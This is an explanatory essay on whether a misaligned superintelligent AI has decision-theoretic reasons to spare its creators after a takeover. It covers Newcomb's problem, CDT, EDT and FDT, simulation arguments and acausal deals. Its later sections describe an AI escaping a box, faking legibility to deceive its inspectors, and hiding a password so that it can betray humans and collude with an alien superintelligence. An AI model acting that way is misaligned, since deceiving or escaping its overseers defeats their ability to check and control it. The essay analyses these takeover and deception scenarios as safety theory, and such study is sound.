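# Should an AI reward its creators, and act as though they might be watching?

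## What is the claim, and what does a reader need to follow it?

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that an AI that doesn't care about its creators, and no longer needs them, could still have selfish reasons to treat them well. The argument uses ideas from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants, and from the philosophical debate about whether we live in a computer simulation. It is usually made about a misaligned AI, one whose goals are not those its creators intended, that has become too powerful for anyone to stop.

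Suppose this has happened and the AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, a standard example of a goal that gives no weight to people. The AI could take the Earth apart for materials, or it could spare the humans by leaving those on Earth alive and free while it uses the rest of the reachable universe. Sparing them would mean giving up one planet's worth of paperclips out of a vast number. The AI has to work out whether doing so would leave it with more paperclips in the end, or fewer.

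### Four reasons to spare

It might have any of four reasons to expect more, and they are easy to run together.

One is monitoring. The creators may still be in charge, and what looks to the AI like a completed takeover may be a test they set up to see what it would do. In that case, they would shut it down for harming people.

Another possibility is that the AI's whole world is a simulation, run as a program. The simulator (whoever runs the program) may reward an AI that spares the simulated humans and switch off one that does not. In this case, the watchers need not be the AI's creators.

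Another reason for an AI to reward its creators is repayment. They may have built or released it only because they predicted that it would treat them well afterwards, so an AI that wouldn't would never have existed. By the time the AI chooses whether to reward them, they have already acted and cannot undo it, so any force this reason has does not depend on what they might do next.

The remaining reason is that other powerful agents may face similar choices in places this AI cannot reach, and some may control things it values. If they reason much as it does, sparing its creators would be evidence that they also choose in ways it would welcome.

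None of this assumes kindness or gratitude. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI will have no human-style honour. It argues that an AI will also have no practical reason to keep its word, because nobody can punish a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) for breaking it. Someone who offers any of the four reasons can agree about honour and still think that a practical reason exists.

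The ideas in this debate have separate origins. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit published the case of a stranded traveller whose rescuer must predict whether he will pay. Rolf Nelson's blog post *Things that could go wrong* (2007) suggested, as a possible last line of defence, deterring a rogue AI by making it doubt that its world was real. Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) traces this idea from Nelson to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where Bostrom calls it "anthropic capture". In a 2018 post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked whether an unaligned AI might be morally valuable, as *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* recounts. In 2022 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that decision theory would not rescue humanity from a misaligned AI, and Matolcsi wrote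 partly in answer to him.

### Newcomb's problem and three decision theories

Whether repayment and evidence count as reasons at all depends on a dispute much older than the worry about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) explain this dispute in *Functional Decision Theory* with a puzzle they credit to a 1969 paper by Robert Nozick. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind.

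Let *p* be the predictor's accuracy. An agent who takes only box B finds the million there with probability *p*, so her expected payoff (each payoff multiplied by its probability, and the results added) is *p* × $1,000,000. An agent who takes both is sure of $1,000 and finds the million only if the predictor erred, which gives $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. Taking one box comes out ahead when

*p* × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − *p*) × 1,000,000,

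that is, when 2,000,000 × *p* > 1,001,000, or *p* > 50.05%. At 99% the figures are $990,000 and $11,000. A predictor barely better than a coin is good enough here because the prize that rides on the prediction is a thousand times the sure one. If box B could hold only $2,000, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. The same ratio will matter to an AI that weighs the Earth against some larger reward.

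Many philosophers reject this calculation because the million is already either in box B or not, and nothing the agent does now can change that. If *q* is the chance that the box is full, taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *q* is.

An agent who reasons in this second way follows causal decision theory (CDT). She chooses the act with the best effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. An agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that would be the best news, given everything it is evidence for. Taking one box is excellent news about what is in it, so she takes one. According to Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, both agents want the best distribution over outcomes, and they differ only in that the CDT agent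 holds fixed what lies outside her control.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a newer theory, functional decision theory (FDT), which Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. An FDT agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of her to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. So when the FDT agent imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that the predictor's model also takes both and that box B is therefore empty. She takes one box, as the EDT agent does, but for a different reason.

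The different grounds matter when a correlation has nothing to do with anyone's reasoning. In another standard puzzle, a lesion causes people both to love smoking and to develop cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An agent who follows the simple version of EDT refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. CDT and FDT agents smoke. The lesion does not contain a model of the smoker, so an FDT agent does not think her decision could determine whether she has it.

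FDT has a much smaller following than its two rivals. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* begins by observing that many in the rationality community (the online circle where much of this debate takes place) take it very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not. Its proponents Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a mathematical result were different. FDT requires this reasoning because the agent has to compare different outputs of its decision procedure, even though a given procedure has only one possible output for a given input.

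### Policies and deals

In a variant of the problem, box B is also transparent, and the predictor fills it only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, will leave the $1,000 behind. When CDT and EDT agents see the million, they take both boxes. The EDT agent does so because she already knows the million is there, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, thinks this is plainly irrational because taking both boxes yields $1,000 more for certain, even though the people who leave the $1,000 mostly end up rich. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that agents disposed to take both boxes will almost never see a full box B. The underlying disagreement is about whether the success of a disposition makes the acts that follow from it rational, and neither side has persuaded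 the other.

An AI deciding whether to repay its creators already knows that it exists, so it is in the same position as someone who can see that the box is full.

An updateless agent follows the policy that was best before it made its observations, even when those observations show that following it will now leave the agent worse off. Scott Alexander gives an example in his essay *The Hour I First Believed*. An infallible predictor tosses a coin. On tails he gives you $1,000,000, provided that you would have given him $5 on heads. The coin lands heads, and he asks for the $5. Before the toss, the policy of paying had an expected value of $499,997.50 (half of $1,000,000 minus half of $5). Now paying just loses you $5. Alexander thinks that most people would keep the money, but that anyone designing an AI ahead of time would want it to pay. The form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer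 is updateless, because its agent chooses a whole policy (a rule that assigns an act to each possible observation) rather than a single act.

Which of the four reasons for sparing the humans matter to an AI depends on its decision theory. Agents of all three kinds can take monitoring and simulation into account, because these work through ordinary causes: someone sees what the AI does and responds. Repayment influences neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent that already knows it exists. It can influence an FDT agent, but only if the creators would have acted differently towards an AI that does not repay. Evidence about distant agents matters to an EDT agent, and to an FDT agent where the correlation arises because those agents run or predict similar reasoning, but a CDT agent ignores it.

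Some of the proposals go further and describe an acausal deal, an exchange between parties who cannot communicate, in which each acts on a prediction of what the other does. The usual model is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

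Alexander puts the players in separate rooms and gives each a perfect simulation of the other's brain. A player who sees that the other plans to defect will defect as well, and both will get the small prize. But each player can also think of terms ("I cooperate if you do"), use the simulation to check whether the other accepts them and would stick to them, and cooperate only if so. The players send no messages, and they don't need to trust each other because each can check what the other will do. Alexander's larger example is close to the case of the paperclip AI. A superintelligence that wants paperclips leaves a small civilization alone in its own universe, and in exchange a benevolent superintelligence in another universe turns an uninhabited star into paperclips.

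That story relies heavily on perfect simulations. Each player's cooperation depends on what the other would actually do, and a player who could only guess at the other's choice could not make its cooperation depend on that choice. If one side will cooperate regardless, an FDT agent on the other side defects and gets a higher payoff.

### What one more planet is worth

Deals need parties who value things differently. An agent values planets linearly if each additional planet is worth as much to it as the last. The paperclip AI values planets this way. The Earth is worth one planet's paperclips to it whether it owns ten planets or ten billion, so owning many planets doesn't make it more willing to give the Earth away. It will still trade, and would give up one planet for any chance above 50% of getting two.

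With diminishing value, each further planet is worth less than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that a group values its holdings at the square root of the number of planets it has. Its first planet adds 1 unit of value, but if it already has a million planets, losing one lowers the total by only about 0.0005. Such a group would happily give up one of its million planets to save its only planet somewhere else. Humans might be in this position across different branches, meaning the different ways that history could go. In one branch they build an AI that shares their goals and end up with many planets. In another they lose control and can hope to keep only the Earth.

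It is debatable whether humans value planets in this way. Matolcsi notes that a total utilitarian (someone who wants the largest possible sum of well-being) would think it a bad trade to give up several planets to save one, while someone who mainly wants friends and their children to live may think it a good one. AIs could differ too. An AI that cares only about its own survival, or about finishing some bounded task, loses almost nothing by leaving the Earth alone.

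### Bostrom's simulation argument

The possibility that the AI is in a simulation needs some support beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. Most writers start from Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, who argued that at least one of three propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilizations at the human level survive to a "posthuman" stage, with most of the technology that physics allows.
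2. Almost no posthuman civilizations are interested in running simulations of their own ancestors.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

The reasoning is short. Let *f*ₚ be the fraction of civilizations that reach the posthuman stage, *f*ᵢ the fraction of those that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, and *N* the average number that an interested civilization runs. The fraction of people with human-type experiences who are simulated is then

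*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* ÷ (*f*ₚ × *f*ᵢ × *N* + 1).

Bostrom takes *N* to be enormous. He estimates that a computer with the mass of a planet could simulate the entire mental history of humankind using less than a millionth of its power for one second. If only one civilization in a hundred becomes able to run such simulations, only one in a hundred of those is interested in doing so, and each interested one runs a million, then *f*ₚ*f*ᵢ*N* is 100 and the simulated fraction is 100/101, or about 99%. The fraction can be low only if *f*ₚ or *f*ᵢ is very close to zero.

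The argument needs two assumptions to get from there to a belief about oneself. The first is that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. The second is that a person with no information about which observers are simulated should set her confidence that she is one of them equal to the simulated fraction. Bostrom thought it sensible to spread belief roughly evenly over the three propositions, rather than conclude that we are in a simulation. He later put the chance of the third at about 20%, according to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper accepted by the journal *Analysis*. The same paper reports a figure of roughly 25% from the philosopher David Chalmers.

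The paper favours the second proposition. It argues that simulated people may build simulations of their own, and that each new layer adds to the load on the computers in base reality, the world that no one is simulating. At some point the machines fail, or someone in a lower layer switches off the layers above to protect himself. A civilization that cannot be sure it is in base reality therefore endangers itself by running simulations, and a prudent one will not run them. This is a reason not to simulate long, detailed histories full of conscious people. It is a weaker reason not to run a short simulation that ends soon after an AI has made its choice, since nobody inside would have time to add another layer. The paper also accepts that simulators could get useful information from runs that need less computing power, with shorter histories and no conscious inhabitants.

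The paperclip AI cannot use Bostrom's figures directly, because his formula counts humans, and the AI would have to count AIs that seem to themselves to have just taken over a world. But Bostrom did see that the possibility of living in a simulation could affect how people behave. He wrote that if nobody can be certain of living in base reality, everybody, including the civilization that really does live there, has to consider that simulators may reward or punish them, "based perhaps on moral criteria". He offered this as speculation and did not argue that simulators would care how anyone behaves.

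## Does an AI owe its creators anything for having been made?

Suppose the paperclip AI has taken over and its creators no longer have any power over it. Suppose also that they could predict, better than chance, how it would treat them once it no longer needed them, and that they built it only because they expected it to spare them. If it had been an AI that doesn't repay, they would have acted differently. Call this the dependence condition. Real creators may well not meet it, but assuming they do makes the case for repayment as strong as possible, because the AI's existence then depends on the choice it is about to make.

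### Three small cases

Parfit's stranded traveller is in much the same position. He is stuck in the desert without money, and a driver who judges people well will take him to town only if she expects him to pay her there. She cannot make him pay. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives a version with an imperfect driver, who rescues 30% of the travellers who would refuse to pay. The traveller counts being left behind as a loss of $1,000,000, so one who would refuse expects to lose 0.7 × $1,000,000 = $700,000. Suppose the driver also rescues 70% of those who would pay, and that the fare is $1,000. A traveller who would pay then expects to lose 0.3 × $1,000,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $300,700.

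Once he is at a cash machine in town, though, the traveller is safe whether or not he pays. If he follows CDT, he keeps his money because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. If he follows EDT, he also keeps it, because he already knows he survived and paying would be evidence only that he is $1,000 poorer. A good judge of character can predict this and will usually leave followers of either theory in the desert.

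Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has the same structure. In the version in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), the predictor forecasts what the agent will do when it can already see the million. An AI's creators would likewise have to predict what it will do after it has won, and its good behaviour while they can still switch it off may be weak evidence of that.

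The three theories part company over what to do with the observation that the box is full. Write *x* for what the agent has observed, *d* for an act and *V* for the value of the outcome. Each theory picks the act that makes a different quantity largest:

- EDT: E(*V* | observation = *x*, act = *d*)
- CDT: E(*V* | observation = *x*, do(act = *d*))
- FDT: E(*V* | do(output of my procedure on input *x* = *d*))

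E stands for the expected value, and the bar means "given". The word "do" marks an intervention, in which the agent imagines setting that one variable, updates whatever depends on it and leaves the rest alone. In the first two lines, the agent treats the observation as settled, so it compares only outcomes in which the box is full. In the third, *x* only identifies which of the procedure's outputs the agent is choosing, so outcomes with an empty box still count. If *x* is "I exist and I have taken over the world", an FDT agent that imagines refusing to repay ends up imagining a world in which nobody built it.

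Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* uses a case called Procreation to show where this kind of reasoning can lead. A man is deciding whether to have a child, which he knows would make his life miserable. He would rather live miserably than not exist, and he has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended staying childless, his father would quite likely have stayed childless, and the man would never have been born. A man who follows FDT therefore has the child and is miserable, while one who follows CDT treats his father's decision as already settled, stays childless and lives happily.

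The son's case is close to the AI's because his own existence is at stake. But "debt" is a misleading word for what moves an FDT agent, since the father gains nothing from his son's sacrifice and need never have wanted grandchildren. The son makes the sacrifice only because a single procedure produces both his choice and his father's. By the same reasoning, if some creators had built only AIs they expected to wreck the Earth, an FDT agent among those AIs would have a reason to wreck it. FDT gives an AI a reason to treat its creators well only if they made good treatment a condition of building it.

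A commenter under Schwarz's post argued that the case is impossible. If father and son are certain to choose alike, then so were the father and the grandfather, and so on back. But the line must start with an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on anyone's sharing his reasoning. He had no reason to accept the misery, so he would have stayed childless and the line would never have begun. Schwarz replied that he meant father and son would probably choose alike, not certainly, so FDT agents can end up in the situation, and he couldn't see even a statistical sense in which they do better there.

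A better reply is that the comparison is lopsided, because Schwarz gives both sons a father who follows FDT. The CDT son therefore benefits from a sacrifice that a CDT father would have refused to make. If each son's father followed the same theory as his son, most of the CDT sons would never be born. One comment on *A reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accordingly lists procreating among the things that "winning agents" do. Part of the disagreement between the two sides is whether never being born counts as losing.

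### How much repayment could cost

An AI that is willing to repay still has to know how much is too much. Let *V* be what existing and winning is worth to it, let *c* be the cost of repaying, and count not existing as 0. The creators build it with probability *a* if it would repay and with probability 1 − *a* if it would not, so *a* measures how well they predict. Before the creators have decided,

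the policy of repaying is worth *a* × (*V* − *c*), and
the policy of not repaying is worth (1 − *a*) × *V*.

Repaying is better when *aV* − *ac* > *V* − *aV*. Collecting the terms in *V* gives (2*a* − 1)*V* > *ac*, or

*c*/*V* < (2*a* − 1)/*a*.

| Creators' accuracy (*a*) | Largest share of *V* worth paying |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

At an accuracy of 0.9, the AI does better with a policy of repaying its creators, even if that means giving up 89% of what it has. At 0.5, the creators' prediction is no better than a coin toss, so the AI's disposition made no difference to whether they built it, and it should give them nothing. For the driver in the example above, *a* is 0.7 and the ceiling is 0.57, so the traveller should be willing to pay up to about $571,000. If the accuracy in Procreation were 0.9, the FDT son should accept a life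 worth only slightly more than 11% of the childless one.

Sparing the humans means giving up far less than any of these ceilings. If the AI values planets linearly and could own a billion of them, *c*/*V* for the Earth is one billionth, and *a* has to exceed one half by only about a quarter of a billionth. An updateless AI that meets the dependence condition at all would therefore have reason to leave the Earth alone, even if its creators were very poor predictors. But the formula only sets a ceiling, and the AI has reason to give up only what its creators made a condition of building it. If they would have built it in exchange for the Earth, they have no claim to anything more.

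The probabilities of building a repaying AI and a non-repaying one need not add up to 1, as *a* and 1 − *a* do. If they are *p* and *q*, repaying is the better policy when *p*(*V* − *c*) > *qV*. The ceiling on *c*, as a fraction of *V*, is then 1 − *q*/*p*, which depends only on the ratio of *q* to *p*. Cautious creators who would build 2% of the AIs that repay and 1% of those that don't could ask for up to half of *V*. Creators who would build either way, with *q* nearly as high as *p*, could ask for almost nothing.

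Counting non-existence as 0 is more questionable, because the paperclip AI cares about paperclips rather than its own existence, and a world without it might still have had paperclips. If that world is worth *U* to the AI, the upper limit on *c* becomes (2*a* − 1)(*V* − *U*)/*a*. If the creators had rejected this AI and built another that also liked paperclips, *U* would be close to *V*, and the AI would have little to be thankful for.

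All of this compares policies as they look before the creators make their choice. But an AI that considers only the world it is in compares *V* with *V* − *c*, and *V* is larger whatever *a* was.

### Is the payer simply worse off?

That last comparison is the core of Schwarz's objection to FDT, and of his verdict on the transparent boxes. He accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better across a population. But he thinks it's fairer to compare how the theories do across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and on that test selfish CDT agents generally do better. He admits he can't prove his test is the right one.

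Schwarz also considers which decision rule an engineer would install in an agent to make it score as well as possible over its lifetime. The case for FDT looks better here, but the best rule depends on whom the agent will meet. His *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* describes a demon who puts a million dollars into an opaque box only for agents who would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the demon's game, but the habitual one-boxers leave with $1,000 and the two-boxers with $1,001,000. He argues that nobody can say which disposition earns more without knowing how common each kind of predictor is. A commenter replied that everyday life has very few such demons and many people who trust those they judge trustworthy. That seems right about people, but it is harder to say what an AI should assume about the creators it might have had,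 since some of them might have preferred an AI that never gives anything away.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes the objection with a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but the agent can see that it contains a bomb that will kill whoever takes it. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to choose the right-hand box, and she is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. An agent that follows functional decision theory takes the left-hand box and dies. *Defending Functional Decision Theory* replies that this happens in one case out of a trillion trillion, and that in nearly all the others the same policy saves $100. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't help the agent who sees the bomb, and neither side has an argument that would persuade the other to change whether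 it judges the policy across all cases or the choice in this one.

The traveller in town has at least had his ride, but the agent in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, an older relative of Alexander's coin-toss story, is asked to pay after receiving nothing. The predictor, here called Omega, asks for $100 if a coin lands tails and would have given $10,000 on heads to someone who pays on tails. Before the toss, the policy of paying was therefore worth $4,950 on average. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so she never had a chance to commit to paying, and she will never meet Omega again. Nesov also makes the coin deterministic, so that it lands the same way in nearly every branch of many-worlds physics and almost nobody in any branch collects the $10,000. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay, while an agent who follows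 updateless decision theory pays.

Commenters invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would *not* have paid Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is *r*, paying is the better policy when 4,950 × (1 − *r*) > 10,000 × *r*, or when *r* is below about 33%. One response was that No-mega can be ignored once Omega has turned up. Another commenter objected that an updateless agent isn't supposed to update on who turned up, and that if she does, she may as well update on the coin too. The better answer is that she needs to judge in advance which predictors are likely. Omega's appearance matters only because it identifies the situation her policy covers. An AI would similarly need to judge which possible creators are likely, without using the fact that these particular ones built it.

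So far the case for paying has rested on averages, but the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which commenters debate under *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, supports paying without them. Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 however it lands, and it gives $10,000 to a player who would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. A player who cares only about the actual outcome refuses either way and gets nothing, while a player who pays either way is certain to gain $9,900. The post's author objects that a player who sees heads would do even better to refuse now and be someone who would have paid on tails, which yields $10,000. The reply is that anyone who refuses on heads for this reason would refuse on tails for the same reason.

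The two-sided game is good evidence that ignoring what didn't happen can leave an agent worse off in every outcome, but it only partly supports repayment. Each refuser in the game ends up $9,900 poorer than she could have been. An AI that exists and refuses to repay, however, is richer than one that exists and repays, and the losses fall on AIs that were never built.

### Worlds known to be unreal

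Anthony DiGiovanni sees no motivation for deciding from a standpoint one no longer occupies (*In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, 2024). He writes that the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". In his view, an agent who gets the chance beforehand should commit to paying, but one who is "born into" the mugging should keep her money. An AI is always born into its problem, because its creators have already made their decision by the time it exists.

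In the comments, Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, objected that agents often have reason to make themselves updateless now, because they expect their future selves to know more but act against their present wishes. In time, updateless agents would then do most of the thinking in the universe, and it would be odd if the correct way to reason were one that hardly anybody uses. DiGiovanni answered that those agents don't update because their predecessors committed them not to, and that he is under no such commitment.

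Dai's second point is harder to answer. Suppose you resolve today that, once you have settled the philosophy, you will become updateless relative to what you believe today. You may later notice that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen, relative to what you believed then, had you known about the idea. Why not act as though you had? DiGiovanni replies that this would correct a mistake only from the viewpoint of a hypothetical predecessor, which he doesn't share. His reply is consistent, but he concedes that he can't call someone wrong who treats updatelessness as a basic principle. Dai thinks it's an open question which earlier beliefs a person should be loyal to, because people don't run a decision theory with a well-defined algorithm that could settle it.

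An AI might have such an algorithm, or it might be as unsettled as people are. The same dispute bears on whether humans who keep control of their future would honour a promise they made before they knew they would keep control.

Some of the disagreement may be about what exists. A commenter on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* notes that updatelessness about ordinary facts fits well with modal realism, the view that every possible world is as real as this one. If so, the money given up on tails benefits a real person elsewhere, and for a paperclip AI that cares about paperclips in all worlds, the branches in which its creators turned it down would be real losses. But modal realism covers only possible worlds, and no possible world contains the same program returning a different answer to the same input. An FDT agent has to consider that impossible case when it asks what its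 creators would have done if it were a refuser. The commenter grants that the metaphysics of such logical cases is much less clear.

### Binding oneself, and rewriting oneself

Defenders of the standard theories can say that their agents only lack a useful ability. If the traveller could bind himself in the desert, so that he had to pay in town, CDT and EDT would both recommend doing so, and he would survive. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne argued in 2004 that a theory isn't at fault when it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2009), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, rejects this because an agent who can bind herself faces a different problem, with more options, and a rule's good results in that problem don't excuse its bad results in the original one.

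Binding wouldn't help the CDT agent in the AI's case anyway. Meacham considers a predictor who makes her prediction before the agent is born. Nothing the agent does can influence that prediction, so even a CDT agent with a perfect ability to bind herself has no reason to bind herself to take one box. An EDT agent with that ability would bind herself if she could do it before seeing the boxes, but an AI that knows it exists is like an agent who has already seen them.

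Meacham sketches a rule he calls committal decision theory, under which an agent performs the act that belongs to the best overall strategy, judged by her initial beliefs and values. She needs no willpower or earlier promise to bind her, and the strategy can still prescribe different acts for different evidence. The theory has a causal and an evidential version, and only an agent following the evidential version takes one box when both boxes are transparent. This refines the claim that only an updateless agent repays its creators, because the agent must also give weight to connections that aren't causal, as an FDT agent does. An agent that judges by its earliest beliefs can still refuse to repay if it counts only what its strategy would cause.

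Meacham notes that "initial" can mean several things. An agent's initial beliefs could be the first ones she had, or the ones she ought to have if she had no evidence. If an AI's first beliefs already include the fact that it exists, it has a reason to repay its creators only on the second reading. The rule also has drawbacks. For example, it implies that a recovering alcoholic who enjoys the company at her local bar should go there, because going and not drinking is the best strategy, even though she expects that she will drink.

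Schwarz adds that a bound agent who takes one box is carrying out a plan, like an automaton, rather than deciding. Creators who managed to train an AI to repay them no matter what happened would get their repayment, but they wouldn't have shown that the AI had any reason to make it. He suggests designing a successful agent differently, as a CDT agent who cares about what happens to others. Such an agent would serve the creators very well, but their AI is misaligned because they tried to build something like it and failed.

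A CDT agent has a reason to rewrite itself to be trustworthy, because predictors treat trustworthy agents better, but this gives it no reason to repay its creators. Suppose it rewrites itself on a Tuesday. Anyone who inspects its code on Wednesday will find an agent that keeps its bargains and will treat it accordingly, so the rewrite causes that benefit. But the creators made their prediction the year before, and nothing the AI does on Tuesday can affect it. By including a commitment to repay them in the new code, the AI would give up *c* and cause nothing in return, so it leaves that commitment out.

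DiGiovanni's advice has the same cut-off, since he would have an agent become updateless relative to the beliefs it holds at the time of the change. So an AI would repay its creators only if it had been updateless from the outset, through design or training, or if an argument like Dai's persuaded it to adopt a standpoint from before it existed.

### How far back would the debt run?

*Decision Theory is multifaceted* asks what it means to choose the policy that is best "from the start". The start could be the moment of decision, the AI's creation or the first data it received, or the beginning of space-time. If it is the moment of decision, the AI has no reason to repay its creators. People tend to overlook that the same is true if it is the AI's creation, since the creators had already decided to make it by then. For the AI to have a reason to repay them, the start has to be before they decided,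 when there was no AI to have beliefs. The creators had makers too, and once the AI goes back that far, it has no obvious place to stop.

Suppose a couple has a child because they expect it to look after them in old age. A child who reasons updatelessly can apply the formula. If the parents, before conceiving the child, could predict its conduct no better than chance, it should be willing to give up nothing for them. If their accuracy was 0.51, it should be willing to give up as much as 4% of the value of its life. That is not a trivial amount, but many children give more, mostly for other reasons.

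The case for owing evolution anything is weaker, because natural selection makes no predictions. Everyone alive descends from ancestors who all reproduced, but those ancestors would have reproduced whatever their descendants decide now. An ancestor who ran the same decision procedure on the same choice, as in Procreation, would be an exception, but early ancestors such as fish never did this. So even if an AI traces its origins back to the beginning of time, it has to consider only those whose actions depended on what it would do.

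Many people in the AI's own day might have had a veto over its creation. An investor, a regulator and a chip supplier, for example, could each have stopped the project, and each might have let it go ahead only because of a forecast about the finished AI. The ceiling of (2*a* − 1)/*a* applies to the AI's total payment, however many people had a veto, and the formula doesn't determine how to divide that payment among them.

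## Did the creators' choice depend on what the AI would do?

The case for repayment requires that the creators would have acted differently towards an AI that doesn't repay. In 2022 Nate Soares argued that real creators won't meet this dependence condition, so an AI that follows FDT will have no reason to repay them. He was criticizing the belief that agents who follow FDT are friendly by nature, not FDT itself, which he helped to develop.

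He starts with a variant of Newcomb's problem. A being called Omicron puts $1,000,000 in one box and $1,000 in another, whatever it expects the agent to do, and lets her take either or both. An FDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. Unlike in the original problem, she would gain nothing by leaving the $1,000 behind, because Omicron puts the $1,000,000 in the other box either way.

An FDT agent also defects in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it, since nothing the agent decides could change what is written there. Soares thinks that people who build a powerful AI without being able to foresee its conduct are like the rock, in that their choice doesn't depend on what the AI would do.

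He allows an exception. Cooperating with rocks pays if enough other players can find out how an agent treats rocks, and would cooperate only with someone who would cooperate with both them and a rock. Suppose 10% of the players she might meet are rocks and the other 90% are players of this kind. On the payoffs used earlier, she gets $1,000,000 every time if she cooperates with everyone. If she defects against rocks, she gets $1,001,000 in a tenth of her games and $1,000 in the rest, or $101,000 on average. With these payoffs, one such player in a thousand would be enough, because exploiting a rock gains her only $1,000.

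An AI that exploits its creators might gain half of everything it can reach, and Soares doubts that it would lose as much by offending strangers. There is less reason for this doubt if the creators want only one planet. But if the AI spared them to impress strangers, the creators' decision to build it would have played no part in that choice.

### A release decided by a guess

Suppose a woman has the paperclip AI locked in a box, it can't manipulate her, and she will release it in exchange for half the reachable universe. Soares thinks this assumes far too much, because a real AI would get past her defences, and in any case some bureaucracy would release it on the grounds that a competitor was close behind. The woman looks over the AI's code, understands part of it, and puts the chance that it will keep the bargain at 50%. That comes to a quarter of the universe on average, which is better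 than she expects from the next AI somebody builds, so she lets it out.

Much later, the AI asks whether she would have kept it locked up if it had been going to betray her. She wouldn't have, because any AI that looked the same to her would have got the same 50% estimate and gone free. In the repayment formula, the probability *q* of releasing a traitor equals the probability *p* of releasing a repayer, so the ceiling on repayment, 1 − *q*/*p*, is zero. The AI would give up half its paperclips and gain nothing by keeping the bargain. Even if her estimate is accurate, and half of the AIs that look like this one keep their word for reasons of their own, this one has no reason to do the same.

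People who inspected a range of AIs would surely approve the friendly ones more often than the hostile ones. Soares agrees, but this compares AIs with different code, and the paperclip AI needs to know about its own. The question is whether the humans could work out if this particular program would keep its word once it was in power, and whether they would have decided accordingly. Rejecting every AI that makes threats during testing is useful, but the paperclip AI made no threats, and it passed for reasons unrelated to its plans for the Earth.

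The smoking lesion problem helps explain why the difference matters. Training might make some AIs both behave well in tests and show real restraint afterwards, so that the two are correlated across many AIs. An FDT agent doesn't count that correlation as a reason to show restraint, just as it doesn't give up smoking because of the lesion.

In the comments, Wei Dai traced some of the optimism Soares was attacking to old remarks by Yudkowsky, which seemed to imply that a human could expect a smart player to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't realized they were discussing humans, and that he had in mind weaker players who could still simulate the stronger ones accurately.

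### Being legible and looking legible

An AI in a box has a strong reason to be legible, meaning that the humans can tell from its workings what it will do later. If they release an AI only when they can see that it will keep the bargain, a legible AI that will keep it gets half the universe instead of nothing. But an AI that only looks legible can break the bargain and get all of it, so Soares argues that the incentive to fake legibility is even stronger. If the AI is made of numbers that nobody fully understands, an honest AI can't offer the humans any argument that a treacherous one couldn't also offer.

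An AI might not need to hide much to betray its creators. Suppose the humans understand most of its mind and assume the rest is harmless complexity, but the part they don't understand contains a password, "potato". An alien superintelligence that inspects the AI finds the password and sees that the AI cooperates only with those who can find it. The AI then betrays the humans and cooperates with the alien, which has no reason to worry. Soares isn't sure how far an AI would take this, since extra machinery lets it exploit more rocks but may scare off partners who can't understand that machinery.

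To trade safely, humans would have to find the promise in the AI's own concepts, check that it means what they think it means, and confirm that no hidden part of the AI's mind will later overwrite it. Soares believes that anyone who could do all this could build an AI that treats people well unconditionally, and so wouldn't need a bargain. For example, they could keep the paperclip AI in storage unless it wrote code for a successor they could verify, which would use 99.9% of the universe as humans would wish and the other 0.1% for paperclips.

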